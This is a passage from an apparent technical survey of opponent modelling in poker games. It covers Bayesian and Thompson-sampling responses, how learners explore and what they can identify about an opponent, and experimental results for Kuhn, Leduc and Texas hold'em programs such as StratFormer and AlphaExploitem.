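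A modeller using Thompson's response would make such tests without planning to. At first, the modeller draws η = 0.1 in half the hands and bets any jack, and draws η = 0.7 in the other half and bets any king. This costs about 0.033 antes per hand, and the cost falls as the evidence comes to favour one value. Whether the MAP response tests the opponent depends on which strategy is most probable. Southey and colleagues warn that a modeller who keeps playing a single response may never fully explore the opponent's strategy.

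Thompson's response can still miss the best way to learn, because the modeller only plays best responses to possible opponents. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) gives an example with k + 1 actions. One of the actions numbered 1 to k is the best, and action 0 is never the best but reveals which one is. A good plan would start with action 0, but Thompson sampling never selects it. Similarly, in Kuhn poker, Hoehn and colleagues note that always betting the jack, calling with the queen and betting the king is never a best response to any opponent who avoids obvious blunders. Thompson's response therefore never uses this strategy, although betting every jack and king tests how often the opponent calls, and calling with every queen tests how often they bluff.

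Thompson's response also does not account for how much of the match is left. The modeller would give up as much expected profit for information in the last hand, when it is useless, as in the first.

Chalkiadakis and Boutilier (2003), in *Coordination in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe how to make this trade-off properly. An action is worth what it can be expected to earn over time under current beliefs, plus the value of the information it provides, which depends on how that information could change later decisions. For a poker match with n hands left and current beliefs b, the same idea gives

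Wₙ(b) = max_σ { E[u(σ, τ) | b] + E[Wₙ₋₁(b′) | b, σ] },

where b′ is the modeller's belief after the hand and W₀ = 0. A modeller who solved this equation would need no separate rule for exploring, and would make a test bluff exactly when its expected benefit exceeded its cost. With one hand left, the second term vanishes and the solution is the BBR.

Computing the best action while still learning about an opponent is generally infeasible because it requires a value for every belief the modeller might come to hold. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier use approximations, such as looking only one step ahead. They tested these in games where two players share the same payoff and must coordinate. In one game, where a mismatch could lose the players 20 points, three rival methods reached the best equilibrium in virtually every run but accumulated less reward than the Bayesian methods because they explored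 regardless of the losses. The games were small and had no hidden cards, so the result supports weighing the losses from exploration but does not show that the approximations would work in poker.

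## What must be observed to learn how often an opponent bluffs

A player sees a bluff only by calling it. Whether they call depends on how often they think the opponent bluffs, so their current estimate affects what they observe next. In Kuhn poker, a first player who believes that ξ, the opponent's bluffing rate with the jack, is below 1/3 folds the queen to a bet, and so does not see any bluffs made against it.

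Overestimates of how often an opponent bluffs are easier to correct than underestimates, because the modeller sees the opponent's cards after calling but not after folding. A modeller who overestimates bluffing will call too often, lose money to kings, and see the cards that correct the estimate. One who underestimates it will fold and never see the bluffs that would correct the estimate, so the mistake can last for a whole match.

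In Kuhn poker, a modeller who acts first can go on believing forever that an opponent never bluffs, even if the belief is false. Suppose the modeller is convinced of this and knows that the opponent calls with the queen at least a third of the time. A best response is then to bet every king, and to pass with the queen and fold if the opponent bets. The opponent therefore gets no chance to bluff against the king, and the modeller folds to every bluff when holding the queen. The only jacks that reach a showdown after a pass are the ones the opponent chose not to bet, so a record of showdowns will contain no bluffs, whatever the true rate. If the opponent in fact bluffs with every jack and calls with the queen at the equilibrium rate, the modeller loses an average of 5/18 of an ante per hand. If the modeller called with the queen and changed nothing else, they would win an average of 1/18.

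### Vexbot's folding trap

Southey and colleagues compared their Bayesian players with Vexbot, an earlier program that models opponents by counting frequencies and has no prior. (They call it Frequentist.) They found that Vexbot can come to predict that its opponent will always be able to show a winning hand. No strategy could produce this, since every player is sometimes dealt bad cards. In the situations affected, Vexbot folds with high probability, and once it folds it can't make the observations that would correct the prediction. Southey and colleagues considered this the main reason that Vexbot did slightly worse than the Bayesian players against an equilibrium opponent in Leduc hold'em.

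A little bad luck can start the process. If a Kuhn opponent bluffs with 60 per cent of jacks, calling with the queen is correct. But a program that calls three bets with the queen has a (1/1.6)³, or about 24 per cent, chance of losing to the king every time. If it estimates its chance of winning as wins divided by showdowns, those three losses give an estimate of zero, and it folds from then on.

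A Bayesian modeller who assumes that the opponent always bets the king learns nothing about the bluffing rate ξ from the same three hands. The opponent would have bet those kings whatever ξ was, and they were dealt kings rather than jacks by chance. With a flat prior, the estimate of ξ stays at 0.5 and the modeller keeps calling.

### Counting the missing jacks

A modeller can also learn something about bluffs without calling them. Hoehn describes two ways to correct a tally for bets that nobody called.

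The first correction is to divide the number of bluffs seen by the modeller's own calling frequency. In Hoehn's example, the first player has faced 12 bets while holding the queen, called nine and seen three jacks. The estimated number of bluffs is 3 ÷ (9/12) = 4. The opponent also passed with five jacks, so the estimated bluffing rate in these hands is 4/9. The first player always calls with the king, and in those hands the opponent bluffed with two jacks and passed with four. Together, the queen and king hands give an estimated 6 bluffs in 15 jacks, or 40 per cent. Without the correction, the count would be 5 in 14, or 36 per cent.

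This correction becomes unreliable when the modeller rarely calls. If the modeller calls one bet in twenty, each bluff seen counts as twenty, and if the modeller never calls, the formula divides by zero.

Hoehn's second method is for these cases and uses the known composition of the deck instead of called bets. In the same example, the second player has held the queen in 19 hands, so the first player should have had the jack in about 9.5 of them. Five jacks appeared at showdowns after both players passed, so the other 4.5 must have been bluffs. This gives a bluffing rate of 47 per cent. The true rate in the example is five out of ten.

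An uneven deal can distort the estimate in a short match. Suppose the first player bets the king four times, and the opponent calls three times with the queen and folds once. On average, the opponent would hold the queen in two of those four hands, so the method estimates that the opponent folded it 2 − 3 = −1 times. Hoehn replaces negative estimates with zero.

The fold likelihood uses the same evidence without producing impossible estimates. When the first player passes with the queen, the opponent either passes and shows a jack, with probability (1 − ξ)/2, or bets, with probability (1 + ξ)/2. If the modeller starts with a flat prior for the bluffing rate ξ and the opponent bets in ten out of ten such hands, the expected value of ξ rises from 0.50 to 0.83, even if the modeller folds every time.

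Folded hands usually contain less information than called ones. When the true bluffing rate ξ is 1/3, a modeller who always folds the queen needs about twice as many hands to estimate ξ as precisely as one who always calls. When ξ is 0.1, the folding modeller needs five or six times as many.

In Kuhn poker, folding too much slows a Bayesian modeller's learning, but it permanently misleads only a program that ignores what it can't observe. Texas hold'em is harder because the modeller can't tell that weak hands are missing on the river without knowing which hands the opponent would still have by then, and this depends on how the opponent plays the earlier rounds. A modeller who folds before the flop learns nothing about bluffs in later rounds.

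### When more data cannot help

Counting missing cards works because some cards are shown. If none are shown, even an unlimited number of hands may not be enough to learn how often an opponent bluffs. A strategy is identifiable if no other strategy would give the same probabilities to everything the modeller can observe.

Ganzfried and Sun's king-or-jack game, in which the modeller never sees the opponent's card, fails this test. The probability of a big bet is (q_K + q_J)/2, where q_K and q_J are the rates of big bets with the king and the jack. After m big bets and n small ones, the likelihood is proportional to

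(q_K + q_J)^m × (2 − q_K − q_J)^n.

It depends only on the sum of the two rates. The three opponents below therefore look identical, although they require different responses:

| Big bets with the king | Big bets with the jack | Big bets overall | Best response to a big bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 60% | fold |
| 80% | 40% | 60% | fold |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | call |

A very long record with 60 per cent big bets would establish that the two rates add up to 1.2. With a flat prior over both rates, the bluffing rate q_J would then be equally likely to take any value from 0.2 to 1. A different prior would give different probabilities within that range, and no amount of play would reduce its influence.

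The data still limit the possible values of q_J, and occasionally those limits are enough to determine whether to call. If the opponent bets big in more than 11 hands out of 12, then q_J must be above 5/6, and calling is right however the bets divide between the two cards.

When neither action reveals a card, Hoehn suggests estimating the two rates by assuming that their ratio is the same as in the initial estimates. For the opponent whose prior rates were 10/13 with the king and 4/13 with the jack, this ratio is 0.4. A 60 per cent frequency of big bets then gives rates of 0.86 with the king and 0.34 with the jack. The data determine only the sum of these rates, and the assumed ratio determines how it is split between them.

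Showing cards after a call would solve the problem, even if the modeller never called the bluffs. A modeller who called only small bets would see a jack in (1 − q_J)/2 of all hands, which is enough to work out q_J. Only a modeller who folds to both bets would still be unable to separate bluffs from strong bets.

### Ganzfried's convergence theorem

Ganzfried proves that a modeller can learn a fixed opponent's strategy in the long run, provided the modeller keeps playing in an informative way. The theorem requires a prior that covers every strategy, as described earlier, and a set of pure strategies for the modeller that meets two conditions:

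- No two opponent strategies produce the same probabilities of observations against every strategy in the set.
- The modeller plays each strategy in the set in a share of hands that does not shrink to zero.

The posterior concentrates on the opponent's true strategy with probability 1 if two conditions hold, identifiability and what Ganzfried calls persistent excitation. The most probable strategy then converges to the true one too.

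The proof compares how well the true strategy and a rival explain the record. In the long run, the average difference in log-likelihood per hand is

Σ_s w_s × D(P_s(true) ‖ P_s(rival)),

where w_s is the share of hands in which the modeller plays s, P_s is the distribution of observations in those hands, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The sum is zero only if the rival predicts the same observations for every s that the modeller keeps playing. The first condition rules this out, so the rival's posterior probability falls exponentially.

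In Kuhn poker, two pure strategies are enough to learn how an opponent plays: betting every card, and passing every card and then folding to a bet. The first shows how often the opponent calls with each card, and the second shows how often they pass. Because the deck is fair, one can infer how often they fold or bet with each card from how often that card doesn't appear.

Ganzfried warns that reaching all of the opponent's information sets is not sufficient. In the king-or-jack game, play regularly reaches both of them, but the modeller still can't learn the two rates. Ganzfried also warns that a best response to the current model may not provide the observations that the theorem requires. The Kuhn modeller in the last section, whose best response was never to open with a bet, would learn how often the opponent bluffs but never how often they call.

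This danger did not matter much in Ganzfried's Kuhn test. The full-search program played a best response to its model and still finished within 0.003 antes per hand of a perfect response. It may sometimes have stopped exploring too early, but the average loss over 100 random opponents can't have been large.

The theorem also does not show how long learning takes. A modeller who plays an informative strategy once every hundred hands satisfies the second condition, but plays it only twice in a 200-hand match.

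### Six opponents in Kuhn poker

Hoehn and colleagues studied how much learning is possible in a match of that length. They divided the second player's possible strategies in Kuhn poker into six regions, each with a different pure strategy as its best response, and picked a fixed opponent at random from each region. The modeller sat in the first seat and explored up to a chosen hand, then stopped learning and for the rest of the match played the response that looked best.

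They compared two ways of learning. The first estimated η, the opponent's calling rate with the queen, and ξ, using a Beta(1, 1) prior for each. While exploring, it played what they call a balanced strategy: bet every jack, call every bet with the queen, and bet half the kings. This gives the opponent equally many chances to call with the queen and to bluff with the jack. Applying the payoff formula to the six opponents gives these winnings, in antes per hand:

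| Calls with the queen (η) | Bluffs with the jack (ξ) | Best response | Balanced exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.67 | +0.098 | +0.063 |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | +0.100 | −0.113 |
| 0.67 | 0.40 | +0.012 | −0.179 |
| 0.50 | 0.29 | −0.013 | −0.136 |
| 0.25 | 0.17 | +0.027 | −0.062 |
| 0.17 | 0.20 | +0.048 | −0.021 |

An equilibrium strategy would get −0.056 against all of these opponents. Exploration loses little or even wins against some opponents and loses a lot against others, and the modeller doesn't know in advance which kind they face.

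The second method, Exp3, makes no attempt to model the opponent. It treats seven complete strategies as experts: the six possible best responses and one equilibrium strategy. It keeps a score sᵢ for each of the K experts and follows expert i with probability

pᵢ = (1 − ψ) × (1 + ρ)^sᵢ ÷ Σⱼ (1 + ρ)^sⱼ + ψ/K.

After a hand that wins w, the chosen expert's score rises by ψw/(Kpᵢ). Dividing by pᵢ compensates for some experts getting fewer hands. Hoehn and colleagues found by experiment that ψ = 0.75 and ρ = 1 worked well. With these values, every expert plays at least 11 per cent of the hands, and the best-rated plays at most 36 per cent.

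A version of Exp3 improved for short matches keeps a separate average for each card, so that a run of kings doesn't inflate the average of whichever expert was playing. It also credits every expert that would have taken the same action. Even with these changes, Exp3 learns from winnings, which are a noisy indicator of an opponent's habits.

Hoehn and colleagues averaged the results over 8,000 trials for estimation and 2,000 for Exp3. To reduce the effect of luck, they calculated the expected winnings of the final response instead of playing out the remaining hands. Estimation came close to the maximum winning rate after about 200 hands against their default opponent, the last in the table. It generally took longer against the others, often several hundred hands. Exp3 had not converged after 900 hands.

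Estimation is slow because any one habit can show up in only a small share of hands. Against the balanced strategy, the opponent has a chance to bluff with the jack in only one hand out of four. After 50 hands, an estimate of the default opponent's bluffing rate ξ has a standard error of about 0.11, and the true rate of 0.20 is only 0.13 below the threshold for calling. After 200 hands, the standard error is about 0.06. For the opponent who bluffs at a rate of 0.29, the modeller would need around 1,750 hands before the rate was two standard errors below the threshold, though a wrong decision against this opponent costs only about 0.02 antes per hand.

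### When to stop exploring

A modeller can profit long before the estimates are accurate. Hoehn and colleagues found that switching to exploitation around hand 50 gave close to the best total winnings in matches of 50, 100, 200 and 400 hands. They conclude that a modeller can switch then without knowing how long the match will last.

In the shortest match, switching at hand 50 of 50 means never exploiting the opponent, so that result is less useful than it sounds. Never switching is reasonable against the default opponent only because balanced exploration happens to lose less to it than equilibrium play does. Against the opponent with η = 0.67 and ξ = 0.40, balanced exploration would lose about 9 antes over 50 hands, compared with 3 for an equilibrium strategy.

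In 2009, Hoehn and colleagues published a longer version of the study in the journal *Machine Learning*. In its online appendix, they report a good deal of variation between opponents but still support switching at around hand 50 as a general rule. The two clear exceptions were the opponents with (η, ξ) of (0.75, 0.80) and (0.67, 0.40), against whom they found that the best plan in a 200-hand match was not to learn at all. They explain that the match was too short for a learner to recover from early mistakes. Learning also had little to add because the initial guess was already good. A modeller who starts from η = ξ = 0.5 will call with the queen and never bluff with the jack, which is right against both opponents.

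The choice of prior produced a similar pattern. The original study compared weak priors, worth two imaginary observations, with strong ones worth twenty. Some were centred on calling and bluffing rates of 0.5, and others on a calling rate of 0.7, which was far from the default opponent's 0.17. The weak priors did clearly better. Suppose the default opponent has faced a bet with the queen 20 times, which takes about 80 hands of balanced play, and has called at exactly the expected rate. The estimates of η would then be:

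| Prior | Initial estimate | Estimate after 20 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| weak | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| weak, badly centred | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| strong | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| strong, badly centred | 0.70 | 0.44 |

Betting the jack is profitable if η is below 1/3. Both weak priors now lead to the right decision, but the strong ones still don't. In the appendix too, a weak prior with a bad centre often does better than a strong prior centred on 0.5. The opponent with η = 0.67 and ξ = 0.40 is again an exception. The strong prior centred on 0.5 did better there, presumably because 0.5 was already on the right side of both thresholds and early bad luck did not push the estimates across them.

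### Learning while playing an equilibrium

A cautious modeller can explore without giving up the guaranteed value of the game. The first player's equilibrium strategies in Kuhn poker all have the same guarantee, but they lead to different observations depending on γ, the probability of betting the king. These figures follow from the equilibrium formulas:

| Exploration strategy | Hands that test calling with the queen | Hands that test bluffing with the jack | Bets the modeller calls with the queen |
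|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium, γ = 0 | 0% | 33% | 33% |
| Equilibrium, γ = 0.5 | 11% | 25% | 50% |
| Equilibrium, γ = 1 | 22% | 17% | 67% |
| Balanced | 25% | 25% | 100% |

Hoehn and colleagues found that equilibria with γ above 0.7 typically led to higher total winnings, because the modeller learned more while playing them. Their appendix identifies γ = 1 as the most reliable choice, whereas results with γ = 0 varied widely from one opponent to another. The table suggests that they varied because the modeller never opens with a bet when γ = 0, so it learns nothing about η and has to rely on the initial guess of 0.5. This guess is harmless against an opponent who calls often but costly against one who folds too much.

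An equilibrium with γ = 1 is almost as informative about calling as the balanced strategy, but it gives the opponent fewer chances to bluff. The choice between them is mostly about risk. Hoehn calculates that the balanced strategy could lose up to 0.417 antes per hand to an opponent who knew about it, compared with 0.056 for any equilibrium. A strategy that explored bluffing as much as possible could lose 0.5.

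Such losses are unlikely in practice because they require the opponent to play a best response to the exploration. Hoehn also tested the balanced strategy on random opponents that a best response would beat by 0.056 antes per hand. The strategy lost an average of 0.091 antes per hand, so 50 hands of it cost about 1.8 antes more than equilibrium play. A best response would earn that back in 16 hands. A real modeller would need longer, because the response it chooses after 50 hands is often not the best one.

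Balanced exploration and equilibrium exploration with γ = 1 each gave the best results against three of the six fixed opponents. Exp3 was generally the weakest of the three methods. Estimation could use the little that was known about the game, including which cards must have been hidden when a player folded, while Exp3 had to learn the value of each strategy from its results.

The longer study also put the modeller in the second seat, where there is only one equilibrium strategy, so the modeller could not choose a safer or more informative one. A player using this strategy calls only one bet in three when holding the queen, and so usually doesn't see the card behind the opening bet. Balanced exploration did better than exploring with the equilibrium strategy against all four first players that Hoehn and colleagues tried. One of them bet 12 per cent of jacks and 60 per cent of kings, and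 called with 65 per cent of queens. Against this opponent, a best response would win only 0.033 antes per hand more than equilibrium play, or less than 7 antes over 200 hands. Exploring with the equilibrium strategy and then exploiting the result did worse than playing the equilibrium throughout, and balanced exploration did only slightly better.

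## Results in Leduc hold'em

In a 200-hand match of Leduc hold'em, many of the opponent's 144 information sets occur at most twice, so many of the modeller's beliefs still come from the prior when the match ends.

### The 2005 experiment

Southey and colleagues ran 1,000 matches of 200 hands for each pairing of players. Three players were Bayesian and used BBR, the MAP response and Thompson's response respectively. Each drew 1,000 strategies from the Dirichlet(2, 2, 2) prior at the start of a match and kept them until the end. The other two players were an exact equilibrium strategy and Vexbot, a frequency-counting program without a prior.

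(Southey and colleagues state that the exact posterior for a Dirichlet prior is computable but expensive. Ganzfried and Sun see no justification for this, but it seems right in principle, since that posterior is a finite mixture of Dirichlet distributions, however many terms it has.)

The results are curves of average winnings, and their order was as follows:

| Opponent | Result |
|---|---|
| Strategies drawn from the prior | All three Bayesian players won more than the equilibrium strategy and Vexbot |
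| Exact equilibrium | The three Bayesian players did about equally well, and Vexbot slightly worse |
| Vexbot | BBR did substantially worse than MAP and Thompson's |

Southey and colleagues drew a new opponent from the prior for each of these matches. The winning rates of MAP and Thompson's settled within ten hands. BBR's was more erratic and took longer to settle, but the three players' total winnings differed little. Such early settling doesn't show that a player has identified the opponent, because it could equally happen when one strategy in the sample has already taken nearly all the weight.

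This collapse happened within 20 hands against the equilibrium opponent, which explains why the three Bayesian players did about equally well. Nobody can beat an equilibrium strategy on average, so these matches measured only how much each player lost. Vexbot lost slightly more than the Bayesian players, mainly because of the folding trap described in the last section. Southey and colleagues consider the independent Dirichlet prior a poor one for an equilibrium opponent, so even a poor prior seems to offer some protection against that kind of mistake.

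The matches against Vexbot are harder to interpret, because Vexbot adapts and the Bayesian players assume a fixed opponent. Southey and colleagues suggest that the posterior took longer to settle on one strategy, so BBR was responding to several at once. With a prior that treats every information set separately, those strategies could require very different play in the same situation. MAP and Thompson's always respond to a single strategy, which would have kept their play more coherent. Another possibility is that Vexbot, which was also learning, could predict BBR more easily. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, and Southey and colleagues draw no firm conclusion.

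### Opponents drawn from the learner's own prior

Most of the Bayesian players' lead over the equilibrium strategy could have come from the prior rather than from learning to exploit their opponents.

Averaged over the Dirichlet prior, an opponent chooses each legal action equally often at every information set. The prior also makes the information sets independent, so a fixed strategy wins as much on average from opponents drawn from the prior as from one who always acts at random. In *AlphaExploitem*, a study of a learned poker program, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) calculated that such a random player would lose 0.658 chips per hand to an equilibrium strategy in Leduc hold'em and 2.375 to a best response, where one chip is the ante. A player who computed the BBR to the prior before the first hand and never updated it would therefore win about 1.7 chips per hand more than the equilibrium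 player.

A player can therefore beat the equilibrium strategy in this test without learning. If the player were learning, its winning rate would rise during the match towards that of a best response to the opponent's true strategy, which Southey and colleagues plotted as an upper limit. The comparison with Vexbot has a similar problem, because the Bayesian players began with the exact distribution that produced their opponents, while Vexbot began with no such information. Southey and colleagues acknowledge that facing opponents drawn from its own prior is the best case for a Bayesian player, and they warn against drawing strong conclusions from these results.

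The opponents drawn from this prior were also weaker than most real players, because they sometimes folded even very strong hands. Each seat has 15 information sets at which the player holds a pair and faces a bet after the board card, and a typical opponent folds more than 5% of the time at every one.

Good results against strategies drawn at random are weak evidence that the modeller would play well against a skilled deceiver. A randomly drawn strategy can bluff often, but it bluffs at the same rate throughout the match, so the modeller can rely on what it learned from past hands. A skilled deceiver would choose bluffs for their effect on the modeller's beliefs and stop bluffing once the modeller had adjusted.

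### StratFormer

More recent programs learn to exploit opponents without computing a posterior. A neural network first trains against a large population of opponents. Its parameters then stay fixed while it plays new opponents, with the record of past hands as part of its input. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe an early example in *In-Context Exploiter for Extensive-Form Games*. Their program won more than equilibrium play in Leduc hold'em after a limited number of hands. They generated some of its training opponents by choosing a random policy at every information set, much as Southey and colleagues drew their opponents. The training population has the same role as a prior, since it determines which opponents the network is prepared for.

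*StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) uses a transformer, a type of network that learns which earlier items in a sequence are relevant to the current one. At each decision, the network receives the visible cards, the state of the betting, and how often the opponent has folded, called and raised so far. It receives these frequencies overall, by round, and by whether the opponent faced a raise.

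The network first learned to imitate an equilibrium strategy. Training against the population then had two phases. In the first, the program mostly played the equilibrium while the network learned to predict the opponent's actions. In the second, the program played the network's own strategy, and for each decision Caen and colleagues computed the best response to the opponent's true strategy as a target to imitate. If the opponent's exploitability ε was below 0.40, the target also included the equilibrium strategy, with weight

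λ = 0.35 × (1 − ε/0.40).

Above 0.40 the network imitated the best response alone.

Although the network has no explicit posterior, this training pushes it towards one of the Bayesian rules, Thompson's response. The network doesn't receive the opponent's true strategy, so it does best in training by giving each action the probability, based on the past hands, that the action is the best response. Acting with these probabilities amounts to using Thompson's response with a new opponent strategy drawn at every decision. Like the original rule, this version accounts for how likely an action is to be right but not for how much is at stake.

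Caen and colleagues trained StratFormer on 50 opponents and tested it on 12 others, six types at two strengths each. They made every opponent by shifting the equilibrium's action probabilities, for example towards calling. Each test consisted of three trials of 3,000 hands, and an equilibrium player received the same cards for comparison. The table gives each opponent's exploitability and StratFormer's gain over equilibrium play, in what Caen and colleagues call big blinds per hand.

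| Opponent's tendency | Exploitability, mild | Gain, mild | Exploitability, strong | Gain, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| raises far too much | 0.46 | +0.173 | 1.26 | +0.821 |
| plays many hands, raises often | 0.25 | −0.020 | 0.60 | +0.193 |
| calls too much | 0.23 | −0.171 | 0.53 | +0.013 |
| plays few hands, mostly calls | 0.33 | +0.071 | 0.53 | +0.046 |
| folds too much | 0.34 | −0.021 | 0.48 | +0.084 |
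| avoids raising | 0.15 | −0.058 | 0.33 | +0.139 |

The average gain is 0.106, or 23 per cent of the average exploitability of 0.46. Nearly two-thirds of the total comes from the strong version of the opponent who raises too much, and without it the average falls to 0.041. StratFormer gained against eight of the 12 opponents. Under Student's t-test, which allows for there being only three trials, five gains and one loss are clear. The loss is to the mild over-caller, against whom StratFormer did 0.171 worse than equilibrium, although a perfect response would have gained 0.23. Caen and colleagues think it bluffed too much against an opponent who rarely folds.

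Equilibrium play wins nothing from these opponents, because Caen and colleagues changed the probabilities only where the equilibrium mixes between actions, and all of those actions are equally good against an equilibrium player. Like the wrong bluffing rates in Kuhn poker, these errors lose money only when someone exploits them. In the tests, the equilibrium player's average winnings over the 12 opponents were almost exactly zero.

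The test was also easier than it sounds because, although the 12 opponents were new to the network, Caen and colleagues made them by the same method as the training opponents and over the same range of exploitability. The results give little evidence of how StratFormer would do against an unfamiliar kind of mistake. Caen and colleagues also retrained the program with various parts changed. Removing the inputs recorded at the opponent's decisions, for instance, halved the average gain to 0.051. But they did not test the program with past hands hidden, so some of the gain could come from a fixed strategy that happens to suit this population, as an unchanging BBR would have suited the opponents of 2005.

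### AlphaExploitem

Murgoci and colleagues did run the test with past hands hidden. AlphaExploitem learns from its own winnings instead of imitating a best response, and its training opponents came from three sources:

- a league of its strongest earlier versions;
- a store of other earlier versions, which may have various weaknesses;
- eight simple strategies with fixed action probabilities, written by hand to represent common styles of bad play.

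One transformer condenses each completed hand into a list of numbers, and another combines these lists into a description of the match so far. Separate parts of the network process the current hand. Unlike StratFormer, the program receives the raw actions and revealed cards, so it has to learn which frequencies matter.

If the training worked perfectly, the program would also learn when to pay for information, as in the equation for Wₙ, using the training population as the prior. The network is not guaranteed to get close to this ideal.

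The eight simple strategies include one that raises 95 per cent of the time, one that nearly always folds and one that always calls. Murgoci and colleagues wrote 12 more for testing only. Some are milder versions of the training strategies, but others are quite different, such as one that usually raises after the board card when it has no pair and usually just calls when it has one.

AlphaExploitem won about 1.0 chip per hand from the eight training strategies. A baseline that trained only against the league and could not see past hands won about 0.5. Murgoci and colleagues also trained a version against the same opponents as AlphaExploitem but without access to past hands, and it too did worse than AlphaExploitem.

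They then hid the past hands from the finished program during testing. These are the averages over eight training runs, in chips per hand:

| Opponents | Past hands visible | Past hands hidden | Equilibrium strategy | Perfect response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 training strategies | 1.10 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 1.53 |
| 12 held-out strategies | 1.16 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 1.92 |

Without past hands, AlphaExploitem won about half as much. Murgoci and colleagues regard the difference as a lower bound on what past hands contribute. It could also be an overestimate, because the program nearly always had past hands to use during training. But it still played reasonably well without them, winning about as much as an equilibrium strategy. Together with the results from the separately trained version, the drop in winnings is good evidence that AlphaExploitem adapts to its opponent during a match.

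AlphaExploitem won slightly more from the held-out strategies than from those it had trained against, which Murgoci and colleagues take as a sign that its skill generalises. But the held-out strategies were also more exploitable. AlphaExploitem captured 62 per cent of the possible gain over equilibrium play from the training strategies but only 45 per cent from the held-out ones, so it did generalise, though less fully than the raw winnings suggest.

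Both learned programs came close to breaking even against an equilibrium opponent, though StratFormer lost 0.050 more per hand than the equilibrium player did. Caen and colleagues describe this as near-equilibrium safety, but an equilibrium opponent does not try to punish mistakes. Measuring safety requires knowing how much an opponent could win by exploiting the programs' adaptation, which neither study measured.

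### Why the scores cannot be ranked

In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model write poker programs in ordinary code. Their best method scored 49.3 in Leduc hold'em, compared with 39.8 for an equilibrium strategy. These scores appear to be totals for 100-hand matches, so they are not directly comparable with AlphaExploitem's 1.10 and StratFormer's 0.106. The equilibrium strategy scored 62.1 against an opponent who always calls. Over 100 hands, that would be 0.621 per hand, close to the 0.639 chips per hand that Murgoci and colleagues calculated for an equilibrium strategy against the same opponent.

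Leduc hold'em has no blinds, so "big blinds" is an ambiguous unit. Murgoci and colleagues use it interchangeably with chips, and their figures fit an ante of one chip. Caen and colleagues probably mean the same, but if their big blind were the two-chip bet of the first round, their figures would have to be doubled to give chips. They also count 936 information sets instead of 288, presumably because they distinguish the two suits.

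Differences between the opponents matter more. Both studies include a "maniac", an opponent who raises far too often. Against Murgoci and colleagues' maniac, the equilibrium strategy wins 0.37 chips per hand and a perfect response wins 2.37. Against Caen and colleagues' two maniacs, the equilibrium strategy wins next to nothing, while a perfect response wins 1.26 from the stronger one. A fairer measure is the share of the possible gain over equilibrium that each method captured. In the next table, one chip is one big blind. The perfect response for Hennes and colleagues combines Murgoci and colleagues' figure for the calling opponent with a win of one chip per hand from an opponent who always folds to a bet.

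| Test | Equilibrium | Method | Perfect response | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caen and colleagues, 12 opponents | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.46 | 23% |
| Murgoci and colleagues, 8 training opponents | 0.41 | 1.10 | 1.53 | 62% |
| Murgoci and colleagues, 12 held-out opponents | 0.53 | 1.16 | 1.92 | 45% |
| Hennes and colleagues, 3 opponents | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 22% |

Even these shares can't be used to rank the methods, because the opponents and the time for learning differed. A player who always raises is easier to recognise than one who calls slightly too often, and one of Hennes and colleagues' three opponents was an equilibrium strategy, from which nobody can gain. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026), whose method belongs with the discussion of limiting losses, reports gains against a different set of opponents, 24 in all. StratFormer played 3,000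 hands in each trial, AlphaExploitem trained on sessions of 100 hands, and the Bayesian players of 2005 had 200.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares a learned exploiter with a Bayesian best response (BBR). Caen and colleagues cite Southey and colleagues but measure StratFormer against equilibrium play and altered versions of itself. Li, Zhang and colleagues compare their exploiter with an equilibrium strategy, a best response and two other learning methods.

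*SAGE* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to combining the two approaches. Its program keeps explicit probabilities for several styles of play and updates them after each game by comparing the opponent's habits with typical figures for each style. A language model receives these probabilities and the equilibrium strategy's recommendation, then chooses the action. The probabilities represent a belief about the opponent, but the language model does not compute the best response to it.

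In Leduc hold'em, removing the belief reduced Chen and colleagues' average winnings by 0.125 chips per game. They played only 60 games against each of six opponents, so the difference amounts to 45 chips. The largest pots in the standard game win or lose 13 chips, so reversing the outcome of two such pots would erase it.

A direct comparison would be easy to run, because Murgoci and colleagues published the action probabilities of all 20 test strategies. A BBR player whose prior contained only the eight training strategies would probably beat AlphaExploitem's 1.10 against them. Most of the eight are distinctive enough for the player to identify within a few hands, after which it would win nearly the full 1.53. But this would again test the learner on opponents drawn from its own prior.

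The 12 held-out strategies would be a more informative test. A prior with only eight candidates could fail badly against them. For example, the training maniac never folds, but a milder held-out version folds occasionally, so its first fold would eliminate the candidate most like it. A prior that allowed some variation around each of the eight would avoid this, and would contain roughly the same knowledge of bad play that AlphaExploitem gained from its hand-written opponents.

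## Results in Texas hold'em

In Texas hold'em a modeller can't learn the opponent's play separately at each information set, so every method has to simplify. Southey and colleagues relied on the expert's ten-parameter prior. Later methods keep less of the Bayesian calculation, and most of them win more convincingly.

### The 2005 experiment

Southey and colleagues ran 280 matches of 200 hands, each against a new opponent drawn from the expert's prior. Their Bayesian player again used a sample of 1,000 strategies. They tested it only with Thompson's response because the MAP response behaves much like it. For comparison, Vexbot and an equilibrium strategy also played opponents from the prior.

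The Bayesian player and Vexbot performed very similarly. The Bayesian player had a small advantage late in the match, but this may have been luck. If a single hand has a standard deviation of 5 big blinds and the two players received different cards, chance could easily produce a gap of 10 big blinds between equally good players after 200 hands, averaged over 280 matches.

This result is disappointing because the Bayesian player had the exact distribution its opponents were drawn from, while Vexbot started with no information about them. Southey and colleagues suggest that 200 hands may be too few to concentrate the posterior on good models of the opponent in such a large game. They add that a substantial advantage over Vexbot may require a prior with strong correlations between many information sets. But the expert's prior already has very strong correlations, since ten numbers determine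 the whole strategy.

The sample may also have been too small. A grid with only two values for each of ten parameters has 1,024 points, so few opponents would have had a close match among 1,000 draws. If one sampled strategy soon took nearly all the weight, as in Leduc hold'em, the player spent most of each match responding to a rough approximation of its opponent. Southey and colleagues don't report the weights for Texas hold'em, so it is unclear whether the posterior concentrated too slowly or on the wrong strategy.

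### A model built from an equilibrium

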